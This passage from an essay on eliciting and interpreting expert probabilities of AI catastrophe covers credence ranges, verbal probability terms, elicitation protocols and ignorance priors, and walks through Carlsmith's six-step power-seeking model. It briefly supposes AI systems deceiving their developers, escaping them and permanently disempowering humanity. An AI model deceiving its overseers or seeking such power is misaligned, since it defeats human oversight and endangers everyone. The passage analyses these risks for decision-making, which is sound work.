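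Lotteries pose a problem for the naive account. Someone holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and a single winner. The draw is over, but she hasn't seen the result. Her credence that she has lost should be 0.999999. Many philosophers would still say that she shouldn't believe she has lost until she checks. If they are right, she can be agnostic about a claim whose probability is far from one half.

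Del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, doesn't accept this verdict, because he thinks statistics alone can justify believing that a ticket has lost. He uses a different lottery, with one more winning ticket than losing tickets. A ticket holder should suspend judgement about whether she has won, although her credence should be slightly above 0.5. But the example refutes only the view that agnosticism is a credence of exactly 0.5. Anyone who allows a range of credences, say from 0.4 to 0.6, can accept it.

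Del Rio takes an argument from Friedman that is a problem for any band of probabilities meant to represent suspended judgement. In it, we know only that an urn contains at least one marble and that every marble is red or blue. It seems reasonable to suspend judgement on whether any particular marble is blue, whether all of them are, and whether at least one is. Suppose there are 14 marbles, and we give each a 50% chance of being blue, independently of the others. The probability that all are blue is then 0.5 multiplied by itself 14 times, or about 0.00006, and the probability that at least one is blue is about 0.99994. With more marbles, these figures get closer to 0 and 1. The band would therefore have to include everything between 0 and 1, and only complete certainty would count as belief. Del Rio finds that absurd, because he believes that it is 5:26 pm but wouldn't bet his life on it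 for a penny.

The argument assumes that the marbles' colours are independent, though nothing in the story establishes this. If whoever filled the urn used a single colour, the probability that all the marbles are blue stays at about one half. But an agnostic is surely allowed to think that the colours might be independent, and that possibility is enough to cast doubt on a narrow band.

The same arithmetic applies to arguments about AI. Suppose someone is agnostic about each of five independent steps in an argument for catastrophe and gives each a 50% chance of being right. She should then put the chance that all five are right at about 3%, which is above A's threshold. With seven steps, the chance is about 0.8%, which is below the threshold. In both cases, she could honestly call herself agnostic about the argument.

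Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, proposed that an agnostic has a vague probability, which covers a range of values. McKaughan and Drake (2012), in *Representing Vague Opinion*, explain that in his approach someone who judges a claim "more likely than not" commits herself only to a probability between 0.5 and 1. They object that people's opinions are not usually uniform across such a range. Hinton, for example, accepts any probability from 1% to 99% but leans towards 10% to 20%.

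Van Fraassen represented the agnostic's probability as a range whose lower limit is zero. This fits badly with Bayesian learning, in which evidence multiplies the odds of a claim. Zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so no evidence can raise the lower limit. Alan Hájek made this point in discussing agnosticism and Pascal's wager. He thinks a rational person could have such a range, but disputes van Fraassen's claim that all agnostics do. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, goes further and calls having such a range dogmatism. He doesn't believe in God, but says that a booming voice followed by the parting of a sea would change his mind, and that such events could never win over someone whose range starts at zero. Bradley Monton also argued, in a 1998 paper listed by PhilArchive, that van Fraassen's representation of the agnostic is inadequate.

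An AI researcher who says "somewhere from 0 to 20%" almost certainly doesn't mean zero in this strict sense. If she did, the bottom of her range would stay at zero no matter how many AI systems escaped from their developers.

Del Rio also objects to ranges that extend to 0 or 1. We can suspend judgement on both "all the marbles are blue" and "at least one marble is blue" and still be more confident of the second, and he argues that such ranges cannot represent this. A defender could reply that each probability in the range for "all" is paired with one at least as high in the range for "at least one", because if all the marbles are blue, at least one is. That reply doesn't work for claims with no logical connection, such as claims about a marble's colour and the survival of humanity.

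Friedman concludes that suspending judgement is a distinct attitude, a settled indecision about a question. She allows that someone who suspends judgement may favour one side, as long as she hasn't decided which is true. This fits Hinton, who can think humanity will more likely survive than not and still be undecided. Brössel and Eder object that an attitude independent of belief should combine freely with it, as desire does. Someone who believes it will rain can also want it to rain, but she can't suspend judgement on whether it will.

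They propose instead that agnosticism depends on both a person's credence and what she thinks of it. In their model, she has several ways of reasoning about a question, each of which suggests a probability, and she weights each by how much she trusts it. Her credence is the weighted average. One expert might give a weight of a quarter to technical arguments that suggest 28%, and three quarters to the history of exaggerated warnings, which suggests 4%. Her credence would be 7% plus 3%, or 10%. She would have good reason to call that figure a wild guess, while an expert who got 10% from one method that she fully trusts would have little.

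On either proposal, an expert can be agnostic and still give catastrophe a probability of 10% or 2%, so an official who hears only that an expert is agnostic should not write down 50%.

### "Fifty-fifty"

An expert who says "50%" may mean only that they don't know. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined why far too many people answer 50 in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. In two studies, they compared an open question, where people could write any number, with a scale that displayed the possible answers. The excess of 50s appeared only with the open question. They attribute it to some people using "fifty-fifty" to say that they had no idea.

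De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, then studied what makes the excess of 50s larger or smaller, using adolescents and adults. People gave fewer 50s when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked about one person's risk. Those less comfortable with numbers gave more. AI researchers are comfortable with numbers, which should make them somewhat less prone to the excess. But the question of whether AI will destroy civilisation concerns a single case and can't be asked as a percentage of a population, so it always has the form that produced more 50s.

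Such answers could change a decision. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 70 put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on average and the other 30 write "50" because they have no idea. The average of all the answers is 22%, just above B's threshold, so those 30 answers might lead a government to order a long delay in AI development.

### "I'm 80% sure" and "there's an 80% chance"

People also state the same probability in two ways, which may correspond to aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty* illustrates aleatory uncertainty with a bingo player who needs one more number to win, and epistemic uncertainty with a juror weighing the evidence about a defendant.

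Gülden Ülkümen, Craig Fox and Bertram Malle tested whether ordinary language follows this distinction. In two years of *New York Times* articles, writers tended to use phrases like "I am 80% sure" for facts that somebody could know, and "there is an 80% chance" for matters of luck. People in their experiments followed the same pattern when they picked the more natural wording for various events. When a speaker described an event in terms of chance, listeners inferred that she was thinking about how often such things happen. When she instead said how sure she was about the same event, they inferred that she was relying on what she knew about that particular case.

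*Newsnight* asked Hinton about a "10% chance", and he answered in the same terms. Viewers who reacted like these listeners would have assumed the figure was based on a record of frequencies, which Hinton says does not exist. If he had said he was 90% sure AI would not kill everyone within ten years, he would have expressed the same probability, but it would have sounded more like the gut feeling he says it is. The wording doesn't change the expected loss, but it does affect what an official thinks the estimate is based on, and so how much she expects further research to change it.

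### How much a probability word can cover

When an expert states a probability only in words, listeners disagree about the number. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. All his colleagues had agreed to the phrase, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

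Thomas Wallsten and colleagues measured this vagueness in the 1980s. They showed people spinners, discs with part of the area coloured to represent a probability, and asked how much better a word such as "doubtful" or "likely" described one spinner than another. They used the answers to draw a curve for each person and word, with a height of 0 at probabilities the word did not describe at all and 1 at those it described perfectly. The curves differed a great deal between people, but each person's were stable. No single definition of "a real possibility" will therefore fit everyone, but the same expert probably means much the same thing by it from one day to the next.

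The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN, tried to prevent misunderstanding by defining its probability words numerically. In its reports "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each one was meant to convey. The volunteers' answers were too close to 50%. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Some had the panel's conversion table, but this worked less well than putting the numbers in the sentences. Budescu's group later found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

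If an IPCC for AI called catastrophe "very unlikely", it would mean a probability of at most 10% on the IPCC's scale. Readers who knew the scale could reject Measure B, because its threshold is higher than 10%, but they still couldn't decide on Measure A. A reader who took the phrase to mean a probability closer to 50% might well think that B was worth buying.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from what people already understood by the words. They asked people for the lowest, highest and best value for each phrase and used the answers to draw curves like Wallsten's. If people think 20% fits "unlikely" better than "very unlikely", the scale assigns 20% to "unlikely". The public understood this scale better than the IPCC's, and a similar scale worked for intelligence analysts.

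Numbers may still be a better choice than words. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and the two together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers produced closer agreement with the intended meaning than words did, helped people distinguish high probabilities from low ones, and led to fewer spurious 50% responses. Adding words to the numbers did not improve the results further. An expert who avoids numbers for fear of misleading people is therefore probably misleading them more by using words.

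### "Non-zero", "non-negligible" and "not unreasonable"

Experts on AI risk seldom use phrases from any probability scale. Hassabis called the risk "definitely non-zero", and his colleague Ibrahim said that it was not zero. Taken literally, these statements exclude only zero, so the probability could be one in a billion or 90%. Most listeners will assume that the speaker has a small number in mind, because someone who thought the probability was 60% would hardly call it non-zero. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't give an official an upper bound.

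An expert who says only that a probability is "non-zero" doesn't have a useful lower bound, even after more evidence comes in. If she accepts every probability above zero, there is no smallest one. Evidence that multiplied the odds by a hundred would raise each of these probabilities, but some would still be below one in a billion.

"Non-negligible" is more informative, because to neglect a risk is to decide not to act on it. The word means that the probability is above the speaker's own threshold for acting. Hassabis also said only that the risk was "probably" non-negligible. Suppose he would neglect anything below 1%, and that "probably" means at least an even chance. Then he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the right figure is 1% or more, so his own probability is at least 0.5%. That minimum isn't high enough for Measure A. If he would neglect anything below 5%, the same calculation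 gives at least 2.5%, which is high enough.

His advice tells us more about his probability than the word "non-negligible" does. He wants about ten times as much work on defining and addressing the risks. If that work had the cost and benefit of Measure A, recommending it would imply a probability above 1%. This inference is rough, because he may want the research partly for other reasons, such as making the company's products more reliable, and then a lower probability would be enough. He also told Fridman that a non-negligible risk was "pretty sobering", which would be an odd description of a one-in-a-million risk.

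A person who calls 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", as Hinton did, could say the same of 3% and 30%. On its own, then, the phrase shows that 10% is among the figures he accepts, but it sets no upper or lower limit. The lower limit comes from his remark in the same interview that it would be silly to say 1%. Together, the two statements justify buying Measure A but don't settle whether to buy B.

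The 10% figure came from the *Newsnight* interviewer, and Hinton might have accepted 5% or 20% just as readily. A year earlier, he had also agreed when Thompson suggested 20% over twenty years. But the two figures imply nearly the same risk per decade, which is some evidence that he was comparing them with his own estimate and not just being agreeable.

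## Asking the expert follow-up questions

An official who can reach the expert can ask what "not unreasonable" implies instead of guessing. *Elicitation* means questioning an expert by a set procedure to obtain probabilities. Analysts use it for subjects on which they have too little data, such as invasive species and new medicines. It also suits people who say they have no number. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight specialists about the flow of steel through American industry for *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, and they point out that experts don't usually have their beliefs ready as probabilities. The interview helps experts construct them, so a careless question can distort the answer.

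### The questions and their order

People who hear a figure before making an estimate, as Hinton did on *Newsnight*, tend to stay too close to it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. An official should therefore not mention a probability until the expert has tried to give one. She can then work through these steps:

1. Fix the outcome, the deadline and what people will be doing to prevent it.
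2. Ask for the lowest probability the expert could defend, then the highest, before any best guess.
3. Compare both limits with lotteries that have known odds.
4. Split the event into steps and ask about each one.
5. Ask for the best evidence that the probability is lower, and the best evidence that it is higher.
6. Read the answers back, point out any conflicts and let the expert revise them.

For Measures A and B, the question could be "How likely is it that by the end of 2050 AI will have killed nearly everyone or permanently taken control away from humanity, if companies continue their present safety work and the government adopts neither measure?" The last condition matters because the 1% and 20% thresholds apply to the risk with neither measure in place.

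Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, ask for the limits first so that experts consider the evidence for fairly extreme values and don't anchor on their own best guess. They ask for "plausible" or "realistic" limits to discourage the uninformative answers 0 and 100%. The order may matter less than they think, since in three online experiments with 550 members of the public, giving the limits first improved best guesses only slightly and had no clear effect on the width of the ranges. A more practical reason to leave the best guess until last is that a reluctant expert may refuse to give one, and by then the official already has the limits.

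Lotteries let an expert compare probabilities without naming any. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, describe a wheel with a grey area. The expert chooses between a prize if the wheel stops on grey and the same prize if the event happens. The questioner changes the size of the grey area until the expert finds the two equally attractive. The fraction of the wheel that is grey is then her probability for the event. Long series of these choices are tiring, so it makes sense to use only a few, to check a direct answer.

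Prizes don't work well when the event is human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect one for predicting it. Betting on survival doesn't solve the problem. If both prizes are paid in 2050, the expert can collect from either the survival bet or the wheel only if humanity survives, and in that case the survival bet is certain to pay. She should therefore always prefer it to the wheel, however likely she thinks extinction is. Leaving out the prizes and asking her which event is more likely works better.

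Comparisons can also improve the answers. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that builds a range from a person's choices, keeping every value those choices don't rule out. In four experiments, its ranges were much less overconfident and its best guesses more accurate than those from eight methods that required people to estimate values directly.

Asking for evidence on both sides has some experimental support too. The psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to imagine that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than the average when people just guessed twice.

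### From "I don't know" to a range

In an invented example of such an interview, an official asks an AI researcher how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. "I don't know," he says. "Nobody does." She asks whether he means that the chances are uncertain or something else, such as that he hasn't studied the question. "I've studied it for years," he says. "The chances are uncertain." She reads out the full question, including the 2050 deadline, and asks for the lowest probability he could defend to a sceptical colleague. "Zero, I suppose. I can't prove it will happen." She points out that defending zero would mean telling the colleague that a catastrophe can't happen, and he agrees that he couldn't do that.

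So she describes an urn of 1,000 balls, one of them red, and asks which is more likely, drawing the red ball or the catastrophe. "The catastrophe," he says. He gives the same answer for five red balls, but with ten he can't say. She then works down from 900 red balls. He thinks drawing a red ball is more likely than the catastrophe at 900 and at 600, but at 500 he can't say. "That's 1% to 50%," she says. "Do you have a best guess?" "No. I'd be making it up."

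The interviewer splits the event into three steps and asks the expert which probabilities he would accept for each. He accepts anything from 50% to 90% for the chance that by 2050 someone will build AI systems capable of taking control. If that happens, he accepts 20% to 75% for the chance that people will fail to make the systems controllable. If they fail, he accepts 20% to 60% for the chance that it will end in catastrophe before anyone can repair the damage. Multiplying the low figures gives 2% for the whole event, and multiplying the high ones gives about 40%.

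"What would you say to someone who thought the risk was lower than that?" she asks. He says that today's systems mostly do what people ask, and that companies have trouble selling ones that don't. "And to someone who thought it was higher?" He says that the tests may work only because the systems are still too weak to fool them. Neither point moves his estimate outside the range. She reminds him that he first said 1% to 50%, and asks which range he would keep. To return to either 1% or 50%, he would have to give one of the steps a figure he has just rejected. He decides that catastrophes that might happen in some other way are too unlikely to move either limit much. He settles on 2% to 40%, though he says he still doesn't know.

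His final answer is more useful than his first because the new range lies entirely above Measure A's threshold, whereas the earlier one began at it. A's net benefit now ranges from 1 to 39 units. B's ranges from a loss of 18 units to a gain of 20, so it is still unclear whether to buy B. He is still agnostic and favours no number within the range.

### What splitting into steps gains and how it can mislead

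The official chose the three steps, and other steps might have given a different range. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith discusses this problem with regard to his own six-step estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The estimate concerns AI systems that outperform people at powerful tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what they could do with power. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have come true.

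| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
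| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. A year later, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

With the steps written down, a critic can change one and keep the rest. Someone who now thinks the first step is 95% likely gets about 7.5% overall. The steps also show which probability a measure would change. If a research programme cut the third figure from 40% to 36% and changed nothing else, it would prevent a tenth of the expected loss, the share assumed for Measure A. An official can ask an expert whether that cut is realistic, which is easier to discuss than a one-tenth cut in the overall risk.

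Carlsmith names three ways the method can mislead. One is that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they may give the later steps too low a probability. For example, someone might give two steps 40% each and multiply them to get 16%. But if the first step came true because AI systems had learned to deceive their developers, the second might well be 80% likely given the first, and the right answer would be 32%.

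The number of steps also affects the answer, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. An official who wanted a low answer could get one by adding steps. Someone who never goes above 90% on any step can give at most 73% to a conclusion with three steps, 53% to one with six and 28% to one with twelve.

Finally, catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for this. But he also notes that a direct estimate, or one with very few steps, can hide how many things have to go wrong.

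As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak reassurance, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. A better check is to ask for the overall probability before mentioning any steps, as the official did, and then have the expert resolve the difference between that answer and the probability calculated from the steps.

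Carlsmith also tried low and high figures for every step, and the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, close to the invented researcher's range. Multiplying all the low figures is reasonable only if the expert could defend them all together. If he would accept a low figure for one step only when another was high, the range should be narrower. The official can test this by reading all the low figures to the expert and asking whether he finds the combination plausible.

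### Whether people will give a range

A real researcher might not cooperate as the invented one does. There is good evidence on how people respond to follow-up questions, though it comes from a survey about dementia. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, analysed answers from 1,255 older Americans without dementia. Interviewers asked them for the percent chance that they would develop it. People who gave a number then said whether it was exact or rounded, and those who had rounded could replace it with a more exact number or a range. If people insisted that they didn't know, interviewers asked whether they were uncertain about the chances or meant something else, and invited those who were uncertain to give a range.

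Only 6.5% of people gave a range at first, but 46.5% had given one by the end of the follow-up questions. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. More educated people were more likely to give a range, which is encouraging for anyone who interviews researchers. About 30% of the people who gave a range gave one that excluded their own first answer, so an expert's first number may be a poor guide to her opinion.

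The survey also gives some reason to doubt that people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Respondents who first answered 50% were about as likely as the others to give a range, and their ranges were no wider. But dementia is a familiar danger, and people may use "fifty-fifty" differently for one that nobody has experienced.

A "don't know" box on a questionnaire would lose most of this information. In *Capturing Richer Information*, Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020) object that the box forces people to either guess or opt out, though most are neither certain nor wholly ignorant. They have people draw an ellipse on a scale instead. Someone with a neutral view circles a small area in the middle, and someone with no idea circles the whole scale. The invented researcher would circle 2% to 40%.

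### How wide the range should be

When experts give ranges for quantities that someone can later check, the ranges are usually too narrow. Falconer and colleagues report that as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. Expertise doesn't prevent this overconfidence. In one experiment, information technology professionals' estimates about their own industry were closer to the truth than students' estimates, but their ranges were also narrower, so they were no less overconfident.

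Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a four-step question that asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the limits. The usual alternative fixes the confidence in advance, for example by asking for an 80% interval. With the four-step question, the analyst converts the expert's interval to the desired confidence level afterwards. Suppose an expert says that AI capable of taking control will arrive between 2034 and 2058, that her best guess is 2040, and that she is 60% sure of the interval. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies the distances from the best guess by 80/60. Six years become eight and eighteen become twenty-four, so the new interval runs from 2032 to 2064.

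Speirs-Bridge's team combined three studies of specialists in public health and ecology. The specialists' 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is better than in earlier research but still overconfident. The four-step question seemed to do moderately better than the fixed-confidence version, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true advantage could be close to zero.

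Nobody will ever be able to check whether the right probability of catastrophe was between 2% and 40%, so these results apply to the researcher's range only by analogy. But they are a reason to be suspicious of a limit close to a threshold. If the lower limit should have been 0.5% instead of 2%, Measure A could lose money in expectation, though only half a unit.

### Percentages, odds and wording

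A range can also depend on the form of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked some college graduates to estimate existential risks as percentages. It asked others to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them the odds of some unlikely events. For AI, the two groups' answers differed by a factor approaching a million. If one group had said 5%, a factor of a million would put the other at 1 in 20 million. The first figure would justify buying Measure A, but the second wouldn't justify buying either measure.

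The test changed two things at once, so the difference may come from the format, the examples or both. Neither answer is clearly correct, because a percentage scale makes it awkward to say anything below 1%, and a list of rare accidents may draw people towards tiny numbers. An official can put the same answer in both forms and ask whether the expert accepts them equally. Someone who says 2% should also accept "one in fifty".

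Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, think that AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them from some of this effect. Their own survey shows that it doesn't protect them from wording in general. In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and gave three randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about extinction:

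| Possible cause of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Yet its median was twice as high, and the 2022 survey had found the same two medians. The reason is probably that the second wording describes a mechanism people can picture. Both medians lie between the two thresholds, so the wording would not change either decision, but the mean for loss of control is close to B's threshold of 20%.

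Questions about dates gave even larger differences. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, in about 2040. Those asked for probabilities in fixed years reached 50% after 34 years, in about 2057. Only the first group thought such machines were more likely than not by 2050. An official who asks about the first step in only one of these ways should expect the format to shift the answer, toward earlier dates when asking for a year and later dates when asking for probabilities.

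The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because its forecasts were changing quickly. Its 50% date for such machines, with both question formats combined, was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first extinction question to an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. This doesn't show that opinion had risen tenfold since 2023, because the audience had chosen to attend, probably included few people comparable to the researchers in the earlier survey, and ticked bands instead of writing numbers. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

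### What the protocols do with a reluctant expert

Several groups have turned such questions into full protocols. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") was a response to the Australian government's requests for better biosecurity decisions. Experts answer in private, see how their answers compare with the others', discuss the question and answer in private again. For a single event, Hemming and colleagues ask for the lowest, highest and best probability. They leave out the fourth question, which asks how confident the expert is, because people struggle to answer it about a probability.

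The facilitator uses the discussion to clear up ambiguities and share evidence. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that discussion removed ambiguities and improved individual judgements. This should help most with an expert who said "I don't know" because the question was unclear. The facilitator doesn't seek agreement, so an expert with thin evidence can keep a wide range.

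The Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF) aims for a shared answer. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) explains that experts first give their own judgements and then discuss them with an experienced facilitator. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would conclude from the discussion. That may suit an expert who, like Hassabis, dislikes giving a precise personal number, because they can describe a reasonable opinion without claiming it as their own. However, the consensus may hide that expert's doubts.

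SHELF produces a spread of probabilities over the possible values of a quantity, so it suits dates better than a single yes-or-no event. In one technique, the expert places chips in boxes that stand for ranges of dates. With 20 chips, each worth 5%, she might put 3 on the years before 2030, 8 on the 2030s, 5 on the 2040s and 4 on "later or never". That gives an 80% chance that the event happens before 2050, and she never has to state a percentage.

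The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, goes furthest to accommodate reluctant experts. Its 2018 guidance on uncertainty lets experts give an *approximate probability*, which can be any range or bound, such as "more than 1%". It also offers a scale of named ranges, including "almost impossible" for 0 to 1%, "extremely unlikely" for 1% to 5% and "unlikely" for 10% to 33%. The boundary at 1% matches Measure A's threshold. Measure B's threshold of 20% falls inside "unlikely", so for B the official would have to ask the expert whether the probability is above or below 20%.

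EFSA also tells experts to list separately any uncertainties they can't put into numbers, and to state what their probability assumes about them. The invented researcher might say that his 2% to 40% assumes no world war halts AI research. Experts should not call such an item "unlikely" or "minor", because that would be estimating something they say they can't estimate. If they can't give any probability, their range is 0 to 100%, and they report the question as inconclusive.

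Whichever protocol the official uses, she needs to record the wording of the questions along with the answers. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a different answer next year reflects new evidence or a new question. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Of these, 23 used some form of expert elicitation to produce figures, but only 4 gave specific details of the method.

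### When the expert can't defend a range

Some experts will still refuse to give limits. In 2005 the climate researchers Milind Kandlikar, James Risbey and Suraje Dessai proposed a ladder of six levels of precision, on which experts choose the most precise level that they can justify. They designed it for quantities such as future rainfall, but it adapts fairly easily to AI:

| Level | Example for AI catastrophe | Measure A | Measure B |
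|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | "10% by 2050, and here is how it divides by decade" | Buy | Reject |
| Bounds | "Between 2% and 40%" | Buy | Open |
| Order of magnitude | "A few per cent" | Buy | Reject |
| Expected direction | "The risk is rising" | Open | Open |
| Ambiguous direction | "Faster progress could make it higher or lower" | Open | Open |
| Effective ignorance | "I have no expectation that I could defend" | Open | Open |

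If an expert gives wide limits, the official should still ask whether she would defend an order of magnitude, because a less precise answer can sometimes settle a decision that the limits leave open. For example, "a few per cent" is enough to reject Measure B, but "between 2% and 40%" is not.

An expert who can't say how large the risk is may still be confident that a research programme would reduce it. From that expected direction, the official at least knows that the programme has a threshold, a level of risk above which it is worth funding.

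## Assigning a number when nothing more can be asked

Some experts won't give an interview, and others will answer every question with "I don't know". An official can then use an *ignorance prior*, a probability set by a rule meant for cases with no relevant evidence. Mathematicians have proposed several such rules, and each works well for some problems. For AI catastrophe, they can produce probabilities from below 1% to above 90%, so the official needs to know what each rule assumes.

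### Equal shares

The oldest rule is the *principle of indifference*. Suppose that k outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, and that nothing we know favours any of them. Each then gets the same probability:

P = 1/k

*An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) traces the rule to the mathematician Jakob Bernoulli, who called it the principle of non-sufficient reason. John Maynard Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference in 1921.

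The best argument for the rule is consistency. The physicist Edwin Jaynes imagined a ball hidden under one of three cups, A, B and C. If someone swapped the labels, we would know exactly as much as before, so our probabilities shouldn't change. Giving each cup a probability of one third is the only assignment that stays the same under every swap. Anyone who gives cup A one half either knows something about the cups or is treating identical information differently.

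The rule of assigning equal probabilities applies only when nothing we know distinguishes the outcomes. A tossed coin can land on heads, tails or its edge, but nobody gives the edge a probability of one third, because we all know how thin coins are. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that we make dice perfect cubes and roll them vigorously so that every face has the same chance. Much of the rule's good reputation comes from objects that people built to satisfy it, whereas nobody has designed the future of AI to make its possible outcomes equally likely.

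### The list of outcomes

The answer also depends on the *partition*, the list of mutually exclusive outcomes among which we divide the probability. An official who lists "catastrophe by 2050" and "no catastrophe by 2050" gives catastrophe 50%. She gives it 25% if she lists four outcomes: nobody builds AI capable of taking control, people build it and keep control, they lose control but recover, or they lose control and catastrophe follows. If she splits catastrophe into six steps that must all happen, as Carlsmith did, and gives each an even chance, it gets 1/64, or 1.6%. She knows the same things about AI in all three cases, yet both measures are worth buying at 50% and at 25%, and only Measure A is at 1.6%.

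"Six" and "not six" clearly shouldn't get equal probability when rolling a die, because "not six" covers five faces. With AI, we have no comparable set of basic outcomes to count. *Against Self-Location* (2024) notes that, for finite lists in general, the outcomes in the original description of a problem may not be the ones to which the rule should apply. More mathematics doesn't help much. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) offers a precise version of indifference within inductive logic, but concedes that measure theory, the standard mathematical basis of probability, can't separate valid uses of the principle from invalid ones.

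Van Fraassen's cube factory shows the problem in its general form. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* describes a version in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about it. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm? Lengths up to 1 cm make up half the possible range, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But the volumes range from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1, so the answer also seems to be 1/8. Using the face area of the same cubes gives a third answer, 1/4.

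One response is to be indifferent about whichever quantity came first in the chain of causes. If the owner built the factory to make boxes of a certain capacity, that quantity is volume. This is sensible, but it uses knowledge about factories. Another response is to average the answers. Averaging those for length and volume gives 31%, and including face area gives 29%. This narrows the disagreement, but someone still has to choose which quantities to include.

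The same applies to risks over time. Someone with no idea of the risk over the next decade might spread her belief evenly from 0 to 100%, which averages 50%. If she instead spreads it evenly over the yearly risk and converts each yearly risk into a ten-year risk, the average is 91%. Yearly risks add up quickly, and at 20% a year the chance of getting through a decade is only 11%.

### How the list changes people's own estimates

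People often lean towards equal shares without meaning to. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reviews experiments in which people seem to start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. When students at the University of Chicago were asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, the median answer was 30%. When the question was how likely it was that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, the median was 15%. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two outcomes (Sunday is hotter or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day.

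Specialists in probability do this too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society how large its membership would be in five years. One group assigned probabilities to four ranges up to 1,000 members and one range above that. The other group had one range up to 1,000 and four above it. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second. If the question had been about AI catastrophe, the layout of the form would have determined whether Measure B was worth buying.

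Knowledge of the subject reduces the effect, as Fox and Clemen report in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They asked business students for the probability that a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below. Some forms listed this as one of four ranges, while others split it into three of the four. For the Jakarta index, which most students knew nothing about, the median answers were 25% and 75%, exactly what dividing the probability equally among the four ranges would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, they were 25% and 50%.

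*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a model that could help correct for this. In it, a stated probability combines the person's evidence with an equal-shares term. If the combination is a simple weighted average, two forms are enough to estimate the weights. For the decision analysts, moving from one range in five to four in five raised the equal share by 60 percentage points and the median answer by 15, so equal shares had a weight of about a quarter. Removing them leaves an underlying estimate of about 9%. The same calculation gives equal shares half the weight for the NASDAQ and all of it for Jakarta, which leaves no underlying estimate for Jakarta. These figures are rough because they compare medians from different groups of people. But an official with several experts could give them forms with different lists and see how far the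 answers move.

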